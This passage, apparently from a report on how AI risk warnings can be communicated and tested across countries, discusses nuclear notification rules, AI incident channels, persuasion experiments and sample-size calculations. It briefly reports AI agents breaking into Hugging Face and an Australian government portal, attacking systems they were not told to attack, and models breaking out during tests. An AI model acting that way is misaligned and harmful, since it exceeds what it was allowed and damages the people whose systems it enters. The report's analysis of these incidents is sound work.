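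### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear accidents. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities told no foreign government. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radiation on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials worked out that it had come from abroad and questioned Moscow. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences that confirmed an accident but gave no measurements.

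Because of the silence, people abroad lost time when they could have kept children from drinking contaminated milk, and they had little reason to believe Soviet reassurances afterwards. In August, Soviet scientists partly restored their country's credibility by presenting a detailed account at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. It impressed many Western experts, who accepted that the operators were mainly to blame. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised that view and put much more weight on faults in the reactor's design, which the Soviet scientists had said too little about. Giving many details can make a speaker seem candid even when the most embarrassing ones are left out.

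Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. A country that has an accident must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the IAEA, any state that the radiation may affect. The notice must include the time, exact location and nature of the accident. The country must then send whatever it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and its protective measures, and update this information as it learns more. The convention also requires each member to name an authority that can send and receive notices at any hour.

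OpenAI's email would not have met most of these requirements. OpenAI waited until it had finished, although the convention's designers asked for early information that they assumed would be incomplete. It also used a public inbox, whereas each country under the convention knows whom to call.

The convention has no penalties, and each government decides for itself whether a release is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia may have had no duty to notify anyone. The episode still shows that a government can stay silent if it doesn't want to report a release.

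Europeans could measure the radiation themselves in 1986 and 2017. AI intrusions leave traces only in computer records, which the victim may never examine. Services Australia did not notice the June breach until OpenAI wrote to it. Countries therefore need notification more with AI than they did with reactors.

### What the incident channel and the Paris Call require

No treaty like the 1986 convention covers AI. The United States and China have come closest to a direct line. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit in September the US announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel gives officials someone to call, but it does not oblige them to report an incident unless the governments also agree which incidents count and how quickly to report them.

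During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, but only in 1971 did they agree to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Existing lines can also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

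Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The channel between the two governments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station and China mistook this for an attack. But it doesn't help countries outside it, such as Australia, Kenya and Brazil.

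Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, but the call is open to more participants.

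The promise of alerts helps the countries that signed, because they can now accuse a silent company of breaking its word. But a company could wait 29 days, as OpenAI did in August and September, and still say that it had shared an alert. The voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act is stricter, asking developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days of learning of it. But those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a developer could follow the code without telling the country whose server its agent had entered.

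## Choosing an argument that informs and persuades

After the American agency has chosen a messenger and decided how much evidence to release, it must decide how to argue. It could tell hospitals that experts are worried, describe a break-in that has already happened, or warn that China will soon have a model just as capable. A badly chosen argument can lead people to a false conclusion even when its facts are true. Researchers have tested some of these arguments on the public, mostly with warnings about human extinction and mostly on Americans.

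### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants were American except half of the 3,000 in the May experiment, who were British. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the content would differ between groups but the tone would not.

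Headlines about catastrophe increased people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If those headlines also distracted people from present harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. This table shows how that concern changed compared with the control group.

| Judgement about present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
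|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects even if every hypothesis were false. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The rise of 0.18 in February was the only figure in the table that was statistically significant after the correction.

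A few headlines therefore don't seem to crowd out concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi reported no follow-up, so the effects may have faded within a day. Five headlines also cannot show what years of news coverage would do.

Critics are also concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry with a single AI team cannot spend the same hours on both extinction and deepfakes, even if its voters worry about both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the charge, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It argues that ChatGPT more plausibly caused both the investment and the fear, and that investment need not distract anyone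 from present harms. This weakens the charge but does not refute it. Settling the question would require comparing how governments and foundations spent their money and staff time before and after the warnings of 2023.

### Experiments on estimates of extinction

Some earlier and smaller studies measured how much a warning changes people's estimates of the danger. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or a video about extinction from AI. It asked them how likely AI was to wipe out humanity within a century, both before and after. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. The study did not measure how long the change lasted.

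It also had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about killer AI can guess what answers the researchers want. The observatory counted a person as affected by an item if their estimate rose at all and as unaffected if it fell, so random changes in people's answers would have produced some apparent successes.

A poll by AI Impacts, a Californian research group, suggests that such random changes are common. The group's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument with replies to it. In 2024 the group tested the arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds. In the main round of 500, people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered, read one argument, then estimated the chance again. About 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate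 rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. Nobody asked them again later.

The poll also included an eleventh text, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers found it more compelling than most of the arguments about human extinction, though it did little to raise their estimates. A campaign that asks people how convincing they find a message can therefore choose one that does little to change their minds.

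In the first round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. The sample is small, so this is only a hint that a speaker who presents both sides may persuade fewer people. However, those who do accept the warning will have heard the main objections to it.

The largest change came from a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Among 89 people in the audience, the median estimate of existential risk if nothing impeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after the event. Estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried beforehand, compared with a median of 11% in AI Impacts' poll. A good speaker might also have changed the audience's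 estimates as much with a weak argument.

Nobody knows the correct probability of extinction, so none of these studies can show whether people ended up closer to the truth. The agency can check this more easily with hospitals, by asking managers who read its warning which software is affected.

### Five ways to argue that AI is dangerous

**Expert agreement.** People who cannot judge a danger themselves can reasonably rely on those who can. But of all the arguments AI Impacts tried, the appeal to expert agreement did worst at raising readers' estimates of the risk. It failed to alarm people because its text suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, which was lower than many readers' own estimates and gave them good reason to lower theirs.

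Saying "experts agree" can also leave it unclear what they agree about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like money and computing power. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. They may worry less because they know less, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject. A speaker can truthfully say that most of these experts thought the danger deserved attention, but not that they agreed on how large it was.

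**A demonstrated failure** shows that such a failure is possible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reaction to what they heard. One story worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and finished with future catastrophes. The attack gave listeners a real event that connected familiar problems with speculative ones. However, focus groups are small, and turning a dial is much like rating how compelling a message is. In AI Impacts' poll, such ratings were a poor guide to belief.

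A vivid failure can make rare behaviour seem common. Anthropic found four serious break-ins in its records, or about one in 120 million. But that rate may be too reassuring, because most of the records presumably had nothing to do with hacking. An honest speaker would say how often models broke out during tests like the ones that went wrong, or admit that nobody has published the number.

**Analogy with other dangerous technologies.** The 2023 extinction statement placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The reasoning is that if two things are dangerous for the same reasons, precautions that worked for one may suit the other. There is little evidence on whether this analogy persuades people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well with Americans, mainly with Trump voters and the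 oldest groups. They also argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved people because many still remembered bombed cities. If so, comparing AI to nuclear war may affect people in Hiroshima and Nairobi quite differently.

Analogies mislead when people carry over the wrong features. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but anyone with the file can copy an AI model onto a disk. A listener who thinks of AI as a bomb may trust border controls too much.

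Instead of asking for trust, a speaker can give a causal story of how the harm would come about. AI Impacts gives one in four steps: people build systems that pursue goals by themselves, nobody works out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, the systems become capable enough to gain power, and they then control the future in ways that people would not have wanted. The listener can examine each step and reject any of them. In the poll, stories in which people misused powerful tools raised estimates more than stories about artificial agents with bad goals. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the order could easily change if the poll were repeated.

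A smooth story can make its ending seem more certain than it is. If a listener gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

A sceptic can mislead people just as easily by dividing the same story into ten steps, giving each an 80% chance, and announcing a risk of 11%. The chance of each step has to come from evidence about that step, and the total should not depend on how many steps someone divides the story into.

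**Local harm.** People can most easily check what is happening to their own jobs and families. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling of four messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. The researchers also note that few people searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots.

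They recommend that campaigners begin with jobs and children. Laws that deal with those problems, such as compulsory testing before release, could also reduce catastrophic risks. This may work politically, though they acknowledge that it might win only minor measures like age limits. It is a weaker way to inform people about catastrophe. The survey measured which messages people preferred, and people may prefer a message because they already believe it. Extinction came last, but respondents had to choose a loser every time, so the result does not show that warnings about extinction have no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi found that they do have one. A campaigner who talks about jobs because she fears extinction should also say that she fears extinction, or her audience may feel tricked when it finds out.

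### Winning a race with China

National rivalry is a sixth kind of argument. It begins with how powerful AI is and concludes that one's own country must develop it before a hostile one does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Officials there already have budgets and committees for competing with China, so a danger presented in these terms quickly becomes someone's responsibility.

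The race argument works poorly as a safety warning because it usually ends in a call to hurry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use it against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The argument also suggests that the danger depends only on who builds the system first. If nobody knows how to control a system, an American one could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

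American voters seem less attached to the AI race than their politicians are. In June 2026, 43% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. In April, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that had an interest in the answer because it wants more protection for artists. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early American study that included a survey experiment on the subject, concluded that anyone who warns of the dangers of an arms race also has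 to explain the policy trade-offs.

None of these studies tested the race argument in Indonesia or Brazil, but there are several reasons to expect it to do badly there. Neither country is a contender, so people there would have to care which other country wins. In Pew's 2025 survey, majorities of Indonesians trusted both the US and China to regulate AI, and accepting the argument would mean giving up their trust in one of them. China is the largest trading partner of both Indonesia and Brazil, and all three belong to BRICS. Brazilians also have reason to doubt American goodwill, since the US imposed 50% tariffs on many of their exports in 2025. Many people abroad may think the US has already lost the race. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead.

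A call for common rules might work better. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between AI policies with randomly varied features. On average they preferred international regulation to national regulation, and in every country they put safety before innovation. But people who favor international rules may still ignore a warning that includes such a call.

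Some listeners in Jakarta and Brasília might welcome talk of an AI race between the United States and China. An Indonesian naval officer who has watched Chinese vessels enter waters near the Natuna Islands may find the American version convincing. A Brazilian minister could use the rivalry to bargain for cheaper chips or a new data centre. But neither of them would learn anything from the argument about how AI might cause harm.

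### Extinction and present harm as seen from poorer countries

People in poorer countries have a further reason to be wary of warnings about extinction, because most of those warnings come from rich countries and describe a future harm. Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that the usual definition of existential risk is too narrow, because whether a hazard threatens a population's survival also depends on how exposed and vulnerable that population is. A shock that a rich country could absorb might destroy livelihoods in a poor one. Their examples of present or near-term dangers include autonomous weapons that a UN panel reported in Libya, pollution from mining and discarded electronics, and chatbots that could replace call-centre workers in the Philippines.

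Their point about vulnerability is sound, and people who plan for floods and earthquakes reason the same way. Their claim that these dangers are as grave as extinction is much harder to accept, because extinction would kill everyone in the Philippines too, and nobody could recover from it. Their call-centre example was premature. They cite a forecast that bots might handle 35% of the work by the end of 2021, but the Philippine outsourcing industry kept growing, to about 1.8 million jobs in 2024. They could still turn out to be right, because today's models are far more capable.

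Singh and Vale could make a better case for putting present harms first. A minister in Manila can retrain people who lose their jobs, but has almost no influence over how a company in California trains its next model. With a small budget, she might do more good by working on the problem she can affect.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues reply to that argument in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). They expect poorer countries to have even less influence later, because the models will arrive over the internet, users can get round national blocks, and the data centres may be abroad. So they argue that these countries should press companies and Western governments while the systems are still being developed. They want governments to appoint study groups specifically on highly capable AI, write its risks into national policy, and form coalitions that companies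 would find harder to ignore than a single country.

Abungu and colleagues discuss six dangers, and the first five grow out of conditions that many poorer countries already face. AI could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make armed conflicts deadlier, help governments watch and silence opponents, manipulate people who trust technology, and spread Western values at the expense of local cultures. The sixth is that companies might fail to control highly capable systems, which could then cause mass death or even extinction. They add that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that had gained least from the technology, and that extinction would betray the concern for future generations found in the traditions of many communities there.

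Some of this rests on thin evidence. Abungu and his colleagues infer that people in poorer countries would be easier to manipulate, partly from surveys in which those people expressed more trust in AI and from research linking education to belief in misinformation. Neither measures how people respond to a manipulative AI system. The paper still shows that the disagreement over extinction risk doesn't simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Abungu, who coordinates a Kenyan research programme, and his colleagues share many of Singh and Vale's worries about jobs and weapons, but treat extinction as one more reason to act.

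Others take a position in between. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risk entirely, but questions why it should rank first, and points to misinformation that was doing damage in Kenya before large language models. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even a small probability of an enormous loss justifies some sacrifice, but this reasoning gives no clear answer when people cannot agree even roughly on the probability.

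### Assumptions behind extinction claims

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that much of the academic literature hides this difficulty. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to identify their assumptions. Many moved from existing AI to "artificial general intelligence" without clearly defining the latter. Many treated extinction as something one could calculate. One paper, for example, suggested that a certain kind of system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, a figure that looks as if someone had measured it. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, money and politics that any such system would depend on.

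Bareis and colleagues turn these complaints into a checklist that a reader anywhere can use. Does the speaker move from a model that exists to one that doesn't? What evidence supports the probability? Does the prediction include power stations and laws? Would the speaker gain from the attention? The questions are just as useful for reassurances, since someone who says that AI will soon hit a limit is also making assumptions about chips and money.

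Their review is less convincing when it concludes that these risks resemble "wishful worries" more than plausible futures, because a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. The review covers only papers in two large databases, and Bareis and colleagues note that critics of extinction claims seem to publish elsewhere, so it may not represent the whole debate. They searched in September 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Those incidents were far from a threat to humanity, but they showed that an agent might attack systems nobody had told it to attack, which had previously been an assumption. The review also draws on an argument that research productivity is falling, and METR's later finding of a speed-up at Anthropic counts against that.

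### One warning rewritten for Kenya

Suppose an American campaign group wants to publicise the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran in May 2026. Its warning begins like this:

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 30% to 90%. Nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show whether the model could beat a well-defended one.

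These four sentences contain the factual claim and its uncertainty, and they stay the same in every country. The rest can change.

| | American version | Kenyan version |
|---|---|---|
| Example | China may soon have a model like this and could turn it on American hospitals. | A county hospital with an old server and nobody watching it at night may be as exposed as the simulated network was. |
| Requested action | Ask your senator to fund the defence of hospitals, so that America stays ahead. | This week, install any missing updates, remove administrator accounts that nobody needs, and copy patient records to a disk that you then unplug. |

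The Kenyan version leaves out China, and so drops a separate forecast that the British tests do not support. It also asks for something a hospital manager can do without new money or a new law. An Oxford student who tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans found that fear raised people's sense of danger, but their support for regulation depended even more on hearing that it could work. If hospital managers are similar, the group should add that an unplugged copy of its records would let the hospital restore them after an attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

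The group should leave out a more dramatic local example, the July 2023 attack that disrupted eCitizen, the portal through which Kenyans apply for passports and other government services. Many readers would remember it, but the attackers flooded the site with traffic instead of breaking in, and nobody has shown that they used AI. Next to the British result, the story would suggest that attackers had already used AI against Kenya.

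The words "American" and "Britain's" give Kenyan readers information they need to judge the source, even if they might put those readers off. If the group dropped the words, some readers would feel misled when they found out.

If the group wrote to Kenya's government instead, it could keep the same four sentences and ask for a survey of hospital defences. It could not honestly use them to ask for the study group on extinction that Abungu and colleagues recommend, because ten attempts on a simulated network provide almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. That request would need a different warning, with its own evidence and its own statement of how uncertain the danger is.

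## Testing a warning in several countries

Before the American agency relies on a warning abroad, it can test how people there respond. Professional instinct is a poor substitute for such a test. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues and compared them with predictions by 1,524 people who work in politics. The practitioners did barely better than chance, including those with long experience or good knowledge of the issue.

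General theories of persuasion don't help much either. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on their own advertisements. Common ideas about what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted little about which ones worked, and how well they predicted varied with the context. An official in Maryland writing for hospitals in Nairobi presumably has even less evidence about what will persuade them.

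### A design for Kenya and Germany

A survey experiment takes weeks, so the agency should run one before it has anything urgent to announce. The test warning should describe a flaw that everyone has already repaired, because showing thousands of strangers a warning about an unrepaired flaw would reveal it to attackers.

Suppose the agency wants to compare two versions of the warning and two messengers. It needs four groups in each country.

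| | American agency | Country's own cybersecurity body |
|---|---|---|
| States only the conclusion | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Adds the test results and their limits | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If the agency compared only groups 1 and 4, it could not tell whether a difference came from the messenger or from the evidence. With all four, it can also find out whether evidence helps an American messenger more than a local one. Both bodies should approve the text beforehand, so that the experiment does not attribute statements to them without their consent.

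A fifth group reads an unrelated article of similar length. If belief averages 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 in all four warned groups, researchers need the fifth group to tell whether it would have been 60 without a warning.

A computer should assign people to groups at random within each country. Any difference between two groups in Kenya, for example, is then due to what they read or to chance. Differences between countries are harder to explain, because nobody can assign nationality at random. If the messenger matters more in Germany than in Kenya, the reason could be that Germans are older on average or have heard more about AI.

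Testing should start with interviews of perhaps fifteen people in each country. The interviewer asks them to explain the warning in their own words and say who they think it comes from. A Kenyan who has never heard of her country's computer incident response team will not react to its name as the agency expects.

The agency should then publish its planned analysis before collecting any data. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of 749 American adults received a briefing on the persuasion strategies that false claims tend to use. The improvement was not statistically significant on the main measure the researchers had registered in advance (*p* = 0.39), but it was, only just, on a secondary one (*p* = 0.047). Without the registration, they could have presented the second result as the main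 one and no reader would have known.

Finally, the agency should ask the same people again some weeks later. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot moved Americans' views on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, of which 0.206 points remained after five weeks. A follow-up matters even more for the choice of messenger, because trusted sources in Hovland and Weiss's experiment had lost their advantage after four weeks. Only 3,412 of Chen and colleagues' 5,198 participants answered the second survey. If more sceptics drop out of one group than another, the groups are no longer comparable, so the agency should report how many people returned from each.

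### Translating the warning and the questions

Many researchers check a translation by having someone else translate it back and comparing the result with the original. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined how well this worked for a large European survey. People who compared the same texts flagged different problems. The method raised many false alarms and, more seriously, missed many real problems.

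Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, recommend teamwork instead of relying on back-translation. Two translators work independently, reviewers go through both versions with them, and an adjudicator decides when the text is ready to test on respondents. Back-translation is still a cheap extra check for gross errors, such as a missing "not". *RealityTest* (2026), a multilingual survey about AI, used back-translation and also asked respondents how well they had understood the text and how natural it sounded.

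Back-translation can easily miss ambiguity in a Chinese warning. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, explains that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety (a system not causing harm) and security (a system resisting attack). Someone translating *anquan* back into English could correctly choose whichever word the original used, so the check would find no error. A Chinese reader could still mistake a warning about a model that harms its users for one about hackers.

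A term may mean different things in different countries even when it is translated correctly. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety and released it in Chinese and English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that many Western readers misunderstood it. Ten of the signatories had helped write official Chinese standards, published the following March, that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of their list of safety risks. A survey that asked people in Beijing and Berlin whether they worried about "AI safety" could therefore be measuring two different worries. A better question would name the harm, such as an AI model helping someone shut down a hospital's computers.

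Using a single translation per language also mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the translation's wording. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of AI models' political neutrality, acknowledges this problem in its own estimate of the effect of language. The agency can separate the two effects by preparing two good Kiswahili versions and assigning them at random. If Kenyans respond differently to them, the agency should hesitate to attribute a difference between Kenya and Germany to nationality.

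### Measuring discernment between good and bad warnings

A message might persuade people of a true warning by making them more inclined to believe any warning. To detect this, the agency can ask all participants, including those who read the unrelated article, to rate several other warnings from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Half should be well supported, with a clear test and an outside check, and half poorly supported, perhaps by one anonymous source. Discernment is the average rating of the well-supported warnings minus the average rating of the poorly supported ones. It should increase if a message improves calibrated trust.

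These invented results show why average belief is not enough.

| What people read first | Belief in well-supported warnings | Belief in poorly supported warnings | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Alarming message | 74 | 66 | 70 | 8 |
| Message explaining the evidence | 66 | 36 | 51 | 30 |

The alarming message raises average belief by 20 points. Belief rises by 14 points for well-supported warnings and 26 points for poorly supported ones, so people become worse at telling the two apart. A campaign that asked only about well-supported warnings would miss this and report a 14-point success. The message explaining the evidence is the better choice, even though it barely changes average belief.

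Messages that encourage doubt can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these made people less likely to believe false claims, but also true ones. All the effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later.

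Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The gap widened by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for unfamiliar claims but hardly changed for familiar ones. That is encouraging for AI warnings, which often concern things the audience has never heard of, though the improvement across all claims could have been due to chance.

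The gap also widens if people simply give more extreme ratings, so Guo and colleagues calculated how often a participant would rate a true claim above a false one. The briefing raised that rate from 76% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

Choosing the warnings to rate is the hardest part. Specialists from several countries should judge the evidence for each warning without knowing who issued it. The well-supported and poorly supported warnings should match in length and tone, or participants may be responding to style. There should also be equal numbers of each, because apparent scepticism may be a side effect of study design, such as including more false items than true ones, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. A poorly supported warning can turn out to be true, so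 the test should score people on the evidence available to them. Including reassurances would also help identify participants who have merely become more frightened of AI, since they will reject the good ones along with the bad.

If the agency varies who appears to issue these warnings, it can calculate the gap between ratings of well-supported and poorly supported warnings for each source. Suppose Germans rate an American agency's well-supported warnings at 55 and its poorly supported ones at 20. They may be wary of the source, but they are paying attention to its evidence. If they rate both at 35, the source's nationality may have stopped them from considering the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers should tell every participant which warnings were poorly supported, so that the experiment doesn't leave people believing them.

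### How many people the test needs

Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations. If belief has a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points.

Chance makes every group's average a little too high or too low. In units of standard deviations, the average of *n* people has a variance of 1/*n*. When one average is subtracted from another, their variances add up, so the standard error of the difference (its typical error) is

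√(1/*n* + 1/*n*) = √(2/*n*).

At the 5% level, an estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push half of all estimates below the line. For 80% of them to clear it, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. To detect an effect of 0.1,

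0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 1,568.

The agency therefore needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups.

To find out whether the messenger matters more in Germany than in Kenya, the agency has to subtract the messenger's effect in one country from its effect in the other. That calculation involves four averages, each with its own error, so the standard error is √(4/*n*) and

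*n* = 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 3,136.

With about 3,140 people in each of four groups, the agency needs some 12,500 in all, four times as many as before.

Small studies would rarely detect such a difference. With 200 people per group, or 800 in total, the standard error is 0.14, so a true difference of 0.1 is only 0.7 standard errors. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through this case in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Only about 10% of such studies would find a significant difference, and their estimates would exaggerate its size more than threefold on average, because no estimate below 0.28 would be significant.

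Researchers often draw the wrong conclusion by testing each country separately. Suppose, in the same small study, that a local messenger raises belief by 0.20 in Germany and 0.10 in Kenya, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the German result is significant, but the difference between the countries is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the messenger matters only in Germany. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, this mistake may be one reason why so many small studies appear to find such differences. The results of Hoes and colleagues could be misread in the same way. Their effects in Hong Kong were mostly not significant but pointed in similar directions, and each group there had only about 280 people, so they are not good evidence that people in Hong Kong respond differently.

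The agency may not need to know whether the two countries differ. To choose a messenger for each country, it needs 3,140 Kenyans and 3,140 Germans, with each sample split into two groups. That is about 6,300 people, half as many as it would need to compare the countries with each other.

Asking people for their opinion both before and after they read the warning reduces the required sample further. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first one multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, 1,570 people per group becomes about 800. However, the first question might affect how people respond to the warning. Methodologists recommended this design after finding little sign of such distortion, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that they relied on just six experiments, all with convenience samples.

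Dropouts raise the required sample size again. If people left at the same rate as in Chen and colleagues' study, the agency would need to start with about 4,800 people per group, or 19,000 in all, to compare the two countries reliably five weeks later.

### What a well-designed test can still get wrong

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help. This seems to be a modest problem online. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the purpose, which made little difference to their answers. The problem may be greater in face-to-face interviews. One safeguard is to include invented stories with some features of true news, as *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) did in an experiment in Pakistan. If participants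 had been calling stories fake just to please the researchers, they would have rejected these more often too, but they did not.

Differences in how people use answer scales are harder to deal with. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) lists translation, interpretation and national habits of answering among the things that can distort a ranking of countries. Mohler and colleagues describe health surveys from four countries in which inconsistent translations of the word "fair" made the answers less comparable. Comparing groups within a country cancels out a habit of giving high ratings, but not a habit of staying near the middle of the scale. That habit would make a warning's effect look smaller than it is. Measuring a practical choice, such as whether to accept a free security check, reduces this problem.

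Online samples, which miss many poor people, can also exaggerate a warning's effect. If, hypothetically, a warning moved the 40% of people who are regularly online by 0.3 standard deviations and didn't move anyone else, an online test would show an effect of 0.3, but the national effect would be 0.12. Interviewing in person helps, but only if people understand the questions. According to University of Michigan survey guidelines, even a well-translated question may work better for educated people than for less educated speakers of the same language.

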